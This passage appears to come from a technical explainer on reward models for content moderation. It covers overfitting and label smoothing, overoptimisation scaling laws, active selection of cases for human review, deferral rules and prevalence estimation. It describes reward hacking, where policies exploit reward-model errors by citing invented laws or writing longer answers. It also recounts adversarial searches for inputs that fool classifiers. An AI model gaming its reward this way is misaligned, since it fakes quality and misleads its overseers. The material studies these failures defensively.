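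Developers limit the damage by stopping training early. Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model's performance on new data can get worse after one pass through the training data. In 2025 the Nvidia team also got its best results from a single pass, and *Command A* (2025), a report by the company Cohere on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" on the second pass. Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping early helps. If all answers start with equal scores, one gradient step moves each score in proportion to the answer's wins minus its losses. In the example, that difference is about 462 for A, about −462 for B, and either 1 or −1 for C, so C ends up in the middle whichever way its one comparison went. This protects the model against an unlucky label on a rare answer, but it also gives a correct label just as little influence.

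Training repeatedly on the same labels helps less than collecting new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human reviewers, so they could produce as many labels as they liked. Four passes over the same data gave the same result as one, but a single pass over four times as much data gave a substantially better result. Reward models of every size did little better than chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. That threshold applies to learning general preferences, and a model that has already learned those may need far fewer labels for one more type of comment.

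### Softening the labels

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training as well as the model. Each label starts at 1, meaning that the reviewer preferred the first output, or at 0. Every round then has three steps:

1. Train the reward model on the current labels.
2. Use the model to predict how likely the reviewer was to prefer the first output in each pair.
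3. Move each label towards that prediction: new label = (1 − γ) × old label + γ × prediction, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer picks.

When a pair has many comparisons, the scores approach their true values before the labels change much. When a pair has few, the scores barely change, so the prediction stays near 50% and the label moves towards 50% too, where it no longer has an effect. The method therefore doesn't need a list of rare pairs, but training has to stop at some point. In the theory, if training continues indefinitely, every label moves to 50% and the model also loses what it learned about common pairs.

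The smoothing experiments used a public Anthropic dataset. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and smaller reward models learned from them. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, but with smoothing the loss on new data kept falling. A policy trained against the ordinary reward model got worse after a few thousand steps, while one trained against the smoothed model kept improving.

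This solves the problem of the unlucky label by ignoring sparse comparisons, as the paper acknowledges. That is sensible if the model's default on the rare type is harmless, but its default for the bus comment is removal. Suppose the model has learned from ordinary comments to remove slurs, and after the first round it still gives only a 27% chance that a reviewer would keep this comment. With γ set to 0.7, as the researchers did for their language models, the reviewer's label would fall from 1 to 0.49 in a single round, which slightly favours removal.

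Later methods make the same trade-off in different ways. Label smoothing sets every label slightly short of certainty from the start, and *GRAM* (2025) describes it as critical for training its reward models. If the target is 0.9 rather than 1, the best score gap for a single comparison is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points, instead of infinity. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trained reward models for music on machine-made labels and then on human ones. Smoothing the machine-made labels raised accuracy on musical quality from 75.2% to 77.8%. Smoothing limits how confident a model can become from one label, but a wrong label still teaches the model to favour the wrong response.

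*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) is closer to Zhu's idea. Its method is for models that score each step of a chain of reasoning, and it softens a label only when the model's prediction strongly disagrees with it. The researchers argue that, once they have filtered the data, strong disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than from a mistake by the model. That is probably true on average, but it is false when a correct label marks an exception to a common pattern, and developers most need to keep those labels.

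Cohere's procedure allows some exceptions. The company trained its reward model first on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabelled by a group of other reward models, and then on about 350,000 better ones. Pairs on which the other models' labels conflicted with the human annotators' went into the lower-quality stage. But Cohere also had a "gold-standard" category, in which the preferred output got a fixed label of 0.999. A platform could put carefully reviewed comments like the one about the bus into such a category, so that a model's labels could not replace the reviewers' judgements.

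### When common cases help

A model may judge a rare type of comment correctly without any labels for that type, because it can learn from other types, which the calculations so far ignore. Suppose the data contain thousands of comments such as "he called me an idiot", which reviewers kept, and thousands of direct insults, which they removed. A model trained on these could learn that it matters who is insulting whom, and apply this to slurs it has never seen quoted.

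Common cases help when the deciding feature changes the judgement in some of them, but they mislead when a simpler rule, such as "slurs mean removal", fits them equally well, just as several lessons fitted the corrected bus comment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, calls a reward model's inference "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

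How accurate a reward model is on unfamiliar inputs depends on how they differ from familiar ones. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that was 72.3% accurate on familiar material. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered its accuracy only to 70.29%, while replacing some words in the responses with random ones lowered it to 65.69%. Much of what the model had learned evidently carried over to other languages. Accuracy could drop much further when the meaning of a familiar cue is reversed, as when a slur is quoted, which neither change tested.

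Nvidia's experience suggests that a reward model's errors on unfamiliar prompts can disrupt training as a whole, as well as the answers to those prompts. The reward model for Nemotron-Cascade was trained on 82,000 comparisons. When the team trained policies on prompts from outside that data, inaccurate scores often made training unstable, and sometimes it collapsed. Wang and colleagues therefore used only prompts that the reward model had already seen. They also left out mathematics, because including it had lowered the score on a mathematics competition benchmark by 2%. They observed the collapse in practice and report no controlled comparison, so it is unclear how often it happens or how unfamiliar the prompts have to be. With prompts restricted this way, the policy gets no direct training on unfamiliar requests, so its behaviour on them depends entirely on what carries over from familiar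 ones.

Larger reward models were more robust. The team trained versions with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and found that the smaller ones scored answers more on style than on quality. With the 7-billion version, the policy raised its scores by writing longer answers, whereas answer length was much more stable with the 72-billion version.

Stabilising techniques extended training with the smallest reward model from 350 steps to 950. One of them squeezed every reward score into the range from −1 to 1 so that no single answer could dominate. Adding it raised the policy's ArenaHard score from 48.7 to 50.8, but its style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8, so at least part of the improvement was in style. With the largest reward model, training was stable without any of these techniques.

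Liu (2025) suggests in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* that reward models fail on rare inputs because they develop separate circuits (groups of neurons that work together) for rare situations. These circuits get little training, so they give overconfident and inconsistent scores, which a policy can exploit. Liu proposes finding the circuits by comparing the model's activity on rare and common inputs, then training on new examples generated to activate the weak ones.

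Liu proposes this account in a position paper that contains no experiments. His evidence that such circuits exist comes from earlier studies of how language models process rare words, and he is guessing that reward models handle rare preferences similarly. He gives an upper bound on the error for rare inputs, with a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of rare examples, but he does not derive it. The method is also hard to apply, because someone who knows how to judge the rare type has to score each generated example correctly.

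### How optimisation finds the errors

A reward model's mistakes about rare cases matter more because optimisation can make those cases common. Suppose 1 in 1,000 notices that the platform's model writes cites a law that doesn't exist. Reviewers usually preferred detailed notices, and none compared a real citation with an invented one, so the reward model scores the notices citing invented laws above all others.

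The developer now improves the system by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n notices and the platform sends the one with the highest score. If n is 1,000, the probability that at least one of them contains an invented law is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63

Suppose a system writes 1,000 drafts for each user and sends the one that a reward model scores highest. If 0.1% of drafts contain a fault that the reward model scores above every sound draft, 63% of users will receive a faulty one. An engineer who read 100 random drafts beforehand would have a 90% chance of missing the fault because none of those drafts contained it.

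| Notices to choose from (n) | Probability that the winner cites an invented law | KL divergence from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 8.2 |

The last column uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, the standard measure of how far best-of-n sampling moves a policy from its starting point. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without explicitly choosing between drafts. If notices that cite the invented laws earn 1 point more than any other notice and β is 0.1, the ideal policy from the previous section cites those laws in 96% of its notices.

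Overoptimisation is training or selecting so hard against a learned score that the score rises while real quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022. Asking people to judge the outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they treated the verdicts of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised a policy against each of the imitations. The imitation's score went on rising, while the true score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true score followed

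- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = a/2b, and by d = a/b the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for values up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both gave better results. The KL penalty did not: in these experiments it had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

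Some of the gap between the two scores comes from selecting on a noisy score. If the learned score is the true quality plus independent noise, choosing the highest score partly selects for noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the learned score is a gain in true quality. True quality should then keep rising, only more slowly, but Gao and colleagues observed that it fell. The reward model must therefore also overrate some outputs, like the notices with invented laws, by far more than ordinary noise would explain.

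The experiment had no human judges, but later work found the same pattern with them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that people preferred a policy's answers after 79 steps of standard reinforcement learning to its initial answers. By step 158, human ratings had dropped severely, even though the learned score had risen throughout.

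Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4 judges quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse, presumably because the policy could exploit other features.

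### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* (ICLR 2026) that overoptimisation comes mainly from a reward model's errors in ranking the best answers. The "tail" is the few excellent answers that a model could give to a prompt, not rare inputs. Both an everyday question and the bus comment have such a tail.

Their theory ranks all the possible answers to a prompt by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assumes that the starting policy is equally likely to produce an answer at any rank. The reward model gets the order partly wrong but uses the same range of scores. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on β and not on the errors, and the average true quality after training is

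∫ q(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Here u is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and q(u) is the true quality of the answer with that score. The factor exp(u/β) grows very quickly. With β = 0.1, the tenth of answers with the highest scores makes up 63% of what the policy writes, and the tenth with the lowest scores makes up less than 0.01%.

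The table uses the formula to show how ranking errors affect average true quality. It compares a reward model that ranks every answer correctly with one that reverses the order of the best 40% of answers and one that reverses the order of the worst 40%.

| β | All correct | Best 40% reversed | Worst 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
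| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

When training is light, the three reward models are almost impossible to tell apart. As training gets stronger, errors among the worst answers stop mattering, while errors among the best produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward model that ranks only the top tenth of answers correctly can still bring a policy close to the best achievable result.

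Errors on bad answers are harmful when the reward model gives a bad answer a very high score, as it does to a notice that cites an invented law. The formula gives heavy weight to the answers with the highest scores, whether or not they deserve them. The last column doesn't show this harm because the reward model there confuses bad answers only with one another, so all of them keep low scores.

A mediocre model rarely writes excellent answers, so the researchers took their examples from stronger models. A conventional reward model might learn to recognise the stronger models' style instead of the quality of their answers. To avoid this, the researchers used rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing two strong answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. For example, after comparing two good replies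 about a patient with serious symptoms, it added the criterion that the reply should call for urgent imaging. A smaller model checked each new answer against the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different versions of the rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of a stronger model of the same size. They also tested how often each version of the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 when comparing pairs of better answers. The table shows the results for medical questions. The agreement figures come from a sample of training prompts.

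| How GPT-4.1 made the rubrics | Wins on medical questions | Agreement on pairs of better answers |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| After comparing one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 42.2% |
| After comparing one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 45.8% |
| After comparing four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 49.2% |
| After comparing four pairs of great answers from more varied models | 34.4% | 47.9% |

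With the simplest rubrics, the policy's win rate peaked early and then fell quickly, but with the most refined ones it stayed high for much longer before declining. The agreement figures look worse than guessing only because the researchers counted ties as errors.

These results fit the theory reasonably well, but the last row does not quite fit. Its rubrics produced the best policy even though they were slightly less accurate on the better answers than those in the row above, so something besides that accuracy must also have helped. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. The researchers did this deliberately to rule out differences in preferences between the two roles, but it means that the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1 and not with people. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test whose criteria came from experts, also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35, so the improvement probably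 does not just reflect GPT-4.1's preferences.

### How hard to optimise on a rare type

If a reward model is less reliable on rare inputs, developers should presumably optimise less hard against it there. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide a way to estimate how much less. They model training as choosing one response from many, where the true quality of the responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons in the data, p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The gain in true quality is then at most

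σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so the data cannot support a larger gain than this formula gives for N = 2pM. A larger K lets the policy search more widely, but once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain no more information to guide the search, and the developer risks overoptimisation.

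For example, if a dataset has 300,000 comparisons and 1 response in 100 is relevant to an ordinary prompt, log(pM) is 8.0, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 8,000 outputs. If only 1 in 100,000 is relevant to a rare prompt, log(pM) is 1.1, which corresponds to choosing the best of 7. A developer who sets one limit for all prompts, based on average performance, would optimise far too hard on the rare ones.

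These figures are only a rough guide. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised quantity and did not vary it in their experiments. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled in place of people. The best achievable gain grew very slowly, in line with √(log M). For their smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line explained 57.1%. The same slow growth appeared when they made a third of the labels wrong at random. This is good evidence that extra data brings diminishing returns, but applying the formula to rare types of prompt is an extrapolation.

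Optimising less on rare inputs also has a drawback, because it leaves the policy close to where it started. The platform's starting policy kept the bus comment only 10% of the time. A tighter limit on optimisation would stop the system from learning to cite invented laws in its notices, but the system would still remove the woman's comment most of the time until the platform found enough similar comments to train it to keep them.

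## Choosing which cases people should judge

The platform can't train its model to keep comments like the one about the bus unless reviewers see some of them, and only one in a thousand comments in a random sample is of this kind. Better training reduces the number of labels a model needs. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), from Meta AI, reports that reinforcement learning used data up to 100 times more efficiently than ordinary training on labelled examples. But a developer still has to decide which comments people should label.

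Suppose the platform receives a million comments a day and its reviewers can judge 2,000 of them. Besides picking at random, the platform has four main ways to choose which comments they judge.

| Method | What it needs | Which cases reviewers see | What their answers produce | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Scores from one or more models | Those with scores near 50%, or on which the models disagree | Training labels | Confident mistakes |
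| Conflict-based selection | A policy, a reward model and several outputs per prompt | Those where the two models rank the outputs differently | Labels for the reward model | Mistakes that both models make |
| Search for failures | A model, and people or a program trying to fool it | Those that fooled the model | New training examples | Failures that nobody looked for |
| Deferral | A confidence estimate and two costs | Those where a mistake would probably cost more than a review | A final decision, and a label | Confident mistakes |

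### Cases on which models are unsure

A moderation model usually gives each comment a probability of breaking the rules. In uncertainty sampling, the developer sends reviewers the comments whose probability is closest to 50%. If the probabilities are accurate, a reviewer's verdict on a comment at 50% provides one bit of information. A verdict on a comment at 99% provides only 0.08 bits, because it nearly always confirms the prediction.

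A score near 50% can have two causes. The model may have seen too few similar comments, or it may have seen many on which reviewers disagreed. To tell these apart, a developer can train several models on different samples of the data and measure how much they disagree:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. The table applies the formula to three comments, using invented predictions from ten models.

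| Comment | Predicted probability of a violation | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about an ethnic group | 50% from all ten | 50% | 0 bits |
| An insult that people coined last week | 5% from five models, 95% from the other five | 50% | 0.71 bits |
| The bus comment | 95% from all ten | 95% | 0 bits |

Uncertainty sampling picks the joke and the new insult, although more labels on the joke will mostly confirm that people disagree about it. Selecting cases where the ten models disagree picks only the insult, where labels will help most. Neither method picks the bus comment, because all ten models learned from similar data that comments containing slurs should be removed.

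*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI combined uncertainty sampling with other methods to build a moderation system. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. The team scored a large random sample of real traffic with its current model, then sent annotators a mixture of random texts, texts that scored above a threshold in some category, and texts that scored closest to 0.5. It also adjusted the mixture so that a group's share grew with the square root of its size. For example, if the groups were languages, a language with 100 times as many texts as another would get only 10 times as many labels.

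To test the mixture, the researchers trained a model on 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 texts from real traffic in each of three rounds. They did this once with texts chosen by the mixture and once with texts chosen at random. About 40% of the mixture's texts belonged to at least one unwanted category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%. The model trained on the mixture's texts also improved more in every category. The experiment tested the mixture as a whole, so it's unclear how much uncertainty sampling contributed. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), describes a related method that Google developed in 2025. A language model labels a large pool of examples, and experts judge only those near the boundary between its labels.

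The high-scoring texts are the useful part of OpenAI's mixture for the bus comment. Suppose the platform's model removes 1% of all comments, including every comment of this type. Comments of this type then make up one in ten removals, so reviewers need to read about 1,500 random removals to find 150 of them, compared with 150,000 random comments. But checking removals doesn't find abuse that the model confidently leaves up.

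### When each answer determines the next question

Uncertainty sampling is a form of active learning, in which earlier answers determine which case a person judges next. This saves effort when earlier answers are a good guide to later ones. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when earlier answers are a poor guide. Their main example is choosing which of two patients should get a kidney.

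Each simulated person had a hidden weight for each of 3 to 15 features, such as a patient's years on the waiting list, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. An algorithm presented the person with 5 to 50 comparisons, fitted a linear model to the answers, and predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons. Keswani and colleagues compared choosing the initial comparisons at random with two active methods. One picked the pair closest to the fitted model's decision boundary. The other, a Bayesian method, used a version of the disagreement formula above to pick the pair whose answer should be most informative.

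Both active methods were more accurate than random questions when the person's preferences stayed fixed and the linear model fit those preferences. The researchers then violated these assumptions one at a time, with 50 simulated people in each setting.

| What changed | When active selection did better | When it did no better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| The person's preferences changed partway through | With 5 features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions | With 10 features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did the same or worse |
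| The person used if-then rules, not a weighted total | With many features, the Bayesian method did slightly better | With few features, both methods did the same or worse |
| The importance of one feature depended on another | When there were few such interactions | The advantage shrank as interactions increased |
| The person used features that the algorithm could not see | When few features were missing | The advantage shrank as more went missing |
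| Answers were noisy, especially in close choices | The Bayesian method did better even with a lot of noise | The boundary method lost its advantage when noise was high |
| The weights themselves varied from question to question | At most, when the variation was small | Both methods did about the same as random questions at almost every noise level |

A change of preferences does the most harm because an active method has by then based its questions on weights the person no longer holds, whereas random questions stay spread over all the features. The active methods would recover eventually, but recovery could take more than 50 questions, and people use active learning because they can't ask many.

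These are simulations, so they can't show how large the effects would be with human reviewers, although people's answers to moral questions do vary from day to day. The assumptions seem especially doubtful for new kinds of cases, because reviewers may still be forming a view and may rely on information the model isn't given, such as the rest of the thread. A platform would be wise to include a good share of randomly chosen questions until its reviewers' answers settle.

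### Conflicts between the policy and the reward model

The selection methods described so far choose cases where a model's scores are uncertain. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses prompts on which the reward model would change the policy's behaviour the most. If the policy is very likely to give an answer that the reward model scores very low, one of the two models is probably wrong, and training will make the policy follow the reward model either way.

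They measure this conflict in two ways, using N outputs that the policy writes for the same prompt. The first measure, the Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS), applies to a single output:

PACS = |(r − mean of r) / (s.d. of r) − (log π − mean of log π) / (s.d. of log π)|

Here r is the output's reward, π is its probability under the policy, and the means and standard deviations are over the N outputs. For example, if an output's probability is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its reward is 0.5 standard deviations below average, its PACS is 2.

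The other measure is based on Kendall's tau, a standard way to compare two rankings:

K-T = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs of outputs that the policy and the reward model rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Liu and colleagues call it a distance, which is confusing because a higher value means more agreement.

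Their procedure has five steps:

1. Have the policy write N outputs for each prompt.
2. Keep the prompts with a K-T below some threshold.
3. Of these, keep the prompts with an average PACS above a threshold δ.
4. If this leaves more cases than reviewers can handle, take those with the highest average PACS.
5. Collect feedback on them, retrain the reward model, and use it to train the policy.

The experiments covered safety and helpfulness. For safety, the researchers trained the policy on 7 categories of harm and the reward model on 8, with only one category in common, so that each model had gaps. Neither model was trained on environmental damage, and the reward model gave a high score of 3.91 to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals.

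In these experiments, the researchers used stronger reward models, and separately GPT-4o, in place of human reviewers. They compared high-conflict cases with an equal number of random ones and scored the resulting policies with the same stronger reward models. The table gives the results at the strictest PACS threshold for each task.

| Cases that received feedback | Source of feedback | Harm score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
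|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Random | Stronger reward model | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Random | GPT-4o | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| High-conflict | Stronger reward model | −2.90 | 3.36 |
| High-conflict | GPT-4o | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Feedback on high-conflict cases clearly helped more than feedback on the same number of random cases. This was also true when GPT-4o gave the feedback, so the result doesn't depend on using the same model for both feedback and grading.

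Liu and colleagues also point out that stricter thresholds gave better results with fewer cases, and take this as evidence that the method finds the most important conflicts. This evidence is less convincing, because random selection also improved when they reduced the number of cases to match. With feedback from the stronger reward model, random selection's safety score improved from 2.27 at the loosest threshold to −0.64 at the strictest. Something other than the choice of cases must therefore explain part of the improvement.

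The method assumes that the policy is generally trustworthy where it and the reward model agree. But they agree on the wrong answer for the bus comment. The starting policy removed it 90% of the time, and the reward model also scored removal higher, so the measured conflict is low and the case would not reach a reviewer. The measure may also count differences that don't matter. Long answers usually have a lower total probability than short ones because they contain more words, so a reward model that favours length will seem to conflict with the policy even where both judge content well.

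### Searching for failures

People can also look for mistakes deliberately. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers added these passages to the training data, along with paraphrases by GPT-3. They later gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

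After the classifier was trained on all these examples, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. But the researchers still found failures, including more blatant ones than the contractors did, partly because they used different tactics. The longer search times therefore show that the classifier is harder for these contractors to fool, but other people may still find failures quickly.

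Testing on random passages would not have revealed the improvement. Among 100,033 ordinary passages, 2,447 contained an injury, and each version of the classifier missed two or three of them. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, which is too wide a range to distinguish the versions.

The low miss rate also depended on a very cautious threshold. The classifier blocked anything that scored above about 0.002, including roughly a quarter of harmless passages. This barely affected the quality of the stories because the language model could write another continuation. A platform can't use such a cautious threshold on users' comments, because blocking a quarter of the harmless ones would silence the people who wrote them.

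Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, automate the search by using the reward model to find its own errors. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

1. Take the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss, meaning that it ranks them correctly by the widest margins.
2. Have a policy trained on the human preferences write a new answer to each prompt. At each step, consider its five most probable next tokens (words or parts of words) and favour the one that gives the lowest reward, while keeping the text readable. This should produce a good answer with a bad score.
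3. Do the reverse with a policy trained on flipped preferences, to produce a bad answer with a good score.
4. Keep the good answers that score below the original rejected answer, and the bad answers that score above the original preferred one.
5. Add these to the training data in the correct order, and train a new reward model from scratch.

On one of two safety datasets, this increased the training data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. The researchers then altered test answers by padding them, capitalising or repeating harmful words, or adding misspellings. On average, these changes reduced the new reward models' accuracy less than the original models', though the method did less well on capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine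 pairs and may be due to chance.

When the researchers instead continued training the existing reward model on only the new pairs, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, little better than guessing. Developers who have collected failures should therefore mix them with ordinary examples.

No person checked REFORM's labels. The method treats an answer as good because a well-trained policy wrote it, and the researchers used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check whether the answers kept their intended character. One example shows why people should check the labels too. A user asked what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank, and the preferred answer suggested glitter. REFORM produced a long, garbled refusal and treated it as a good answer that the reward model had scored unfairly low, at −3.56. Many reviewers would probably give it a low score too. Pathmanathan and Huang note that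 developers could add human labels at this stage, which seems a good use of reviewers' time.

The search also starts from prompts in the training data, where the reward model already does well. It can find a misspelled or long-winded version of a familiar case, but it is unlikely to find a kind of request that the data lacks. Searching beyond the five most probable tokens found more failures but made the text less readable.

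### Passing a case to a person

A platform also has to decide what to do with each comment as it arrives. Its system can handle the case itself or pass it to a person, which is called deferral. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes moderation workflows that reserve reviewers' effort for hard cases.

A simple rule is to defer when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a review. Let p be the probability that the model's decision is right, L the cost of a wrong decision, and c the cost of a review. If reviewers are always right, the system should defer when

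(1 − p) × L > c

With a review cost of 2 and an error cost of 100, the system should defer to a person whenever 1 − p is above 0.02, which means its confidence is below 98%. If leaving up a credible death threat has a cost of 1,000, the system should defer a decision to leave content up unless it is at least 99.8% confident that the content is not such a threat.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong with probability e, the condition becomes (1 − p) × L > c + e × L. An error rate of 10% lowers the threshold from 98% to 88%, and the 40% error rate of the hurried reviewers from the previous section lowers it to 58%. Giving reviewers more time can save money. If it raises the cost of a review from 2 to 6 but lowers the error rate from 10% to 2%, the total expected cost of a deferred case falls from 12 to 8.

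The rule only works if p is accurate for the case at hand. Suppose the model judges 100,000 comments, each with 99.5% confidence. It gets 500 of them (0.5%) wrong, including all 100 that resemble the bus comment. Its confidence is right on average, so it would pass a standard calibration check. The expected cost of a mistake is 0.5 per comment, which is less than the review cost of 2, so the system defers none of them. The mistakes on the 100 comments like the bus comment cost 10,000, whereas reviewing those comments would have cost 200.

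A stricter threshold wouldn't single out these comments. If the platform deferred everything below 99.6% confidence, it would have to review all 100,000.

Markov and colleagues report that earlier versions of OpenAI's model wrongly classified, with high confidence, the text "black women." as hateful. The model could also misclassify "all immigrants." as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with this phrase were hateful. Those examples came from the *HateCheck* tests.

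The team found some of these problems by having people try to make the model fail, and then generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject could be a group of people or an object such as a black blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the model's average precision on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Average precision measures how well the model ranks hateful texts above others.

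A system can also defer comments to people when they look unlike its training data, even if it is confident about them. This would help with the first claims about a new vaccine, but less with the bus comment, which consists of familiar words, including a slur that appears many times in the training data.

### Correcting for the choice of cases

Cases selected for review give a misleading picture of ordinary performance. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They rated as unsafe 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated and 2.7% of random posts. Estimating the share of harmful content from the moderated posts would give a figure 31 times too high. Looking only at those posts would also leave out the harmful ones that Bluesky had missed.

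If the platform knows how likely it was to select each comment, it can correct such estimates by weighting each reviewed comment by 1 divided by its probability of selection. Suppose the model flags 10,000 of the day's million comments. Reviewers find 500 violations in a random sample of 1,000 flagged comments and 10 in a sample of 1,000 unflagged ones.

| Group | Comments | Reviewed | Violations found | Weight of each | Estimated violations |
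|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 9,900 |

Violations make up 25.5% of the reviewed comments, but the weighted estimate for all comments is 1.49%. By the same estimate, about two thirds of all violations are among comments the model didn't flag. The estimate is right on average but imprecise, because each violation found in the unflagged group counts as 990. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.1%.

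*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system Pinterest built on this principle. The system estimates what share of each day's views went to content that broke a given policy. It samples views at random, but a machine learning model raises the chance of selecting content that many people saw or that looks risky, and the estimate corrects for these unequal chances. A language model then labels the sample, and Pinterest checks its labels against a trusted set.

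Weighting corrects for uneven sampling, but not for wrong labels. If the language model mistakes reports of abuse for abuse, the estimate will be wrong however well Pinterest draws the sample. Counting views also gives little weight to a comment few people see, even if its removal matters a great deal to its author.

Selected cases can also distort a model's confidence. Suppose a platform trains a model on data in which 40% of texts are violations, as in Markov's selected sample, when the real share is 3.4%. If the selected violations and harmless texts are otherwise typical, the model will overestimate the odds of a violation by a factor of about 19. A text that it rates as 98% likely to break the rules is then only 72% likely to do so. The deferral rule would let the system remove that text without review, even though the expected cost of a mistake is 28 and a review costs 2. Developers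 can fix this by weighting the training examples or by dividing the model's odds by 19.

Weighting cannot correct for comments that had no chance of being selected. If reviewers only see comments scored near 50%, their labels contain no information about comments scored at 99%. The usual remedy is a random audit, in which the platform reserves part of its reviewers' time for randomly chosen comments. Markov and colleagues selected a share of their data at random so that it would match real traffic.

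To check the annotators' work, however, auditors reviewed 10 texts in each category that annotators had labelled as violations and 10 that the model rated above 50%. They did not use random samples because about 97% of random texts were harmless, so an annotator who marked everything as harmless would have seemed very accurate.

A platform can similarly audit its removals separately from the comments it keeps. If it checks 200 random removals a day, about 20 will resemble the bus comment, and reviewers should soon notice the pattern. Mistakes among the comments it keeps are much harder to find, because a random sample of 200 will usually contain no examples of a rare type of abuse that the model misses.

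## A worked case: human ratings of rare driving scenes

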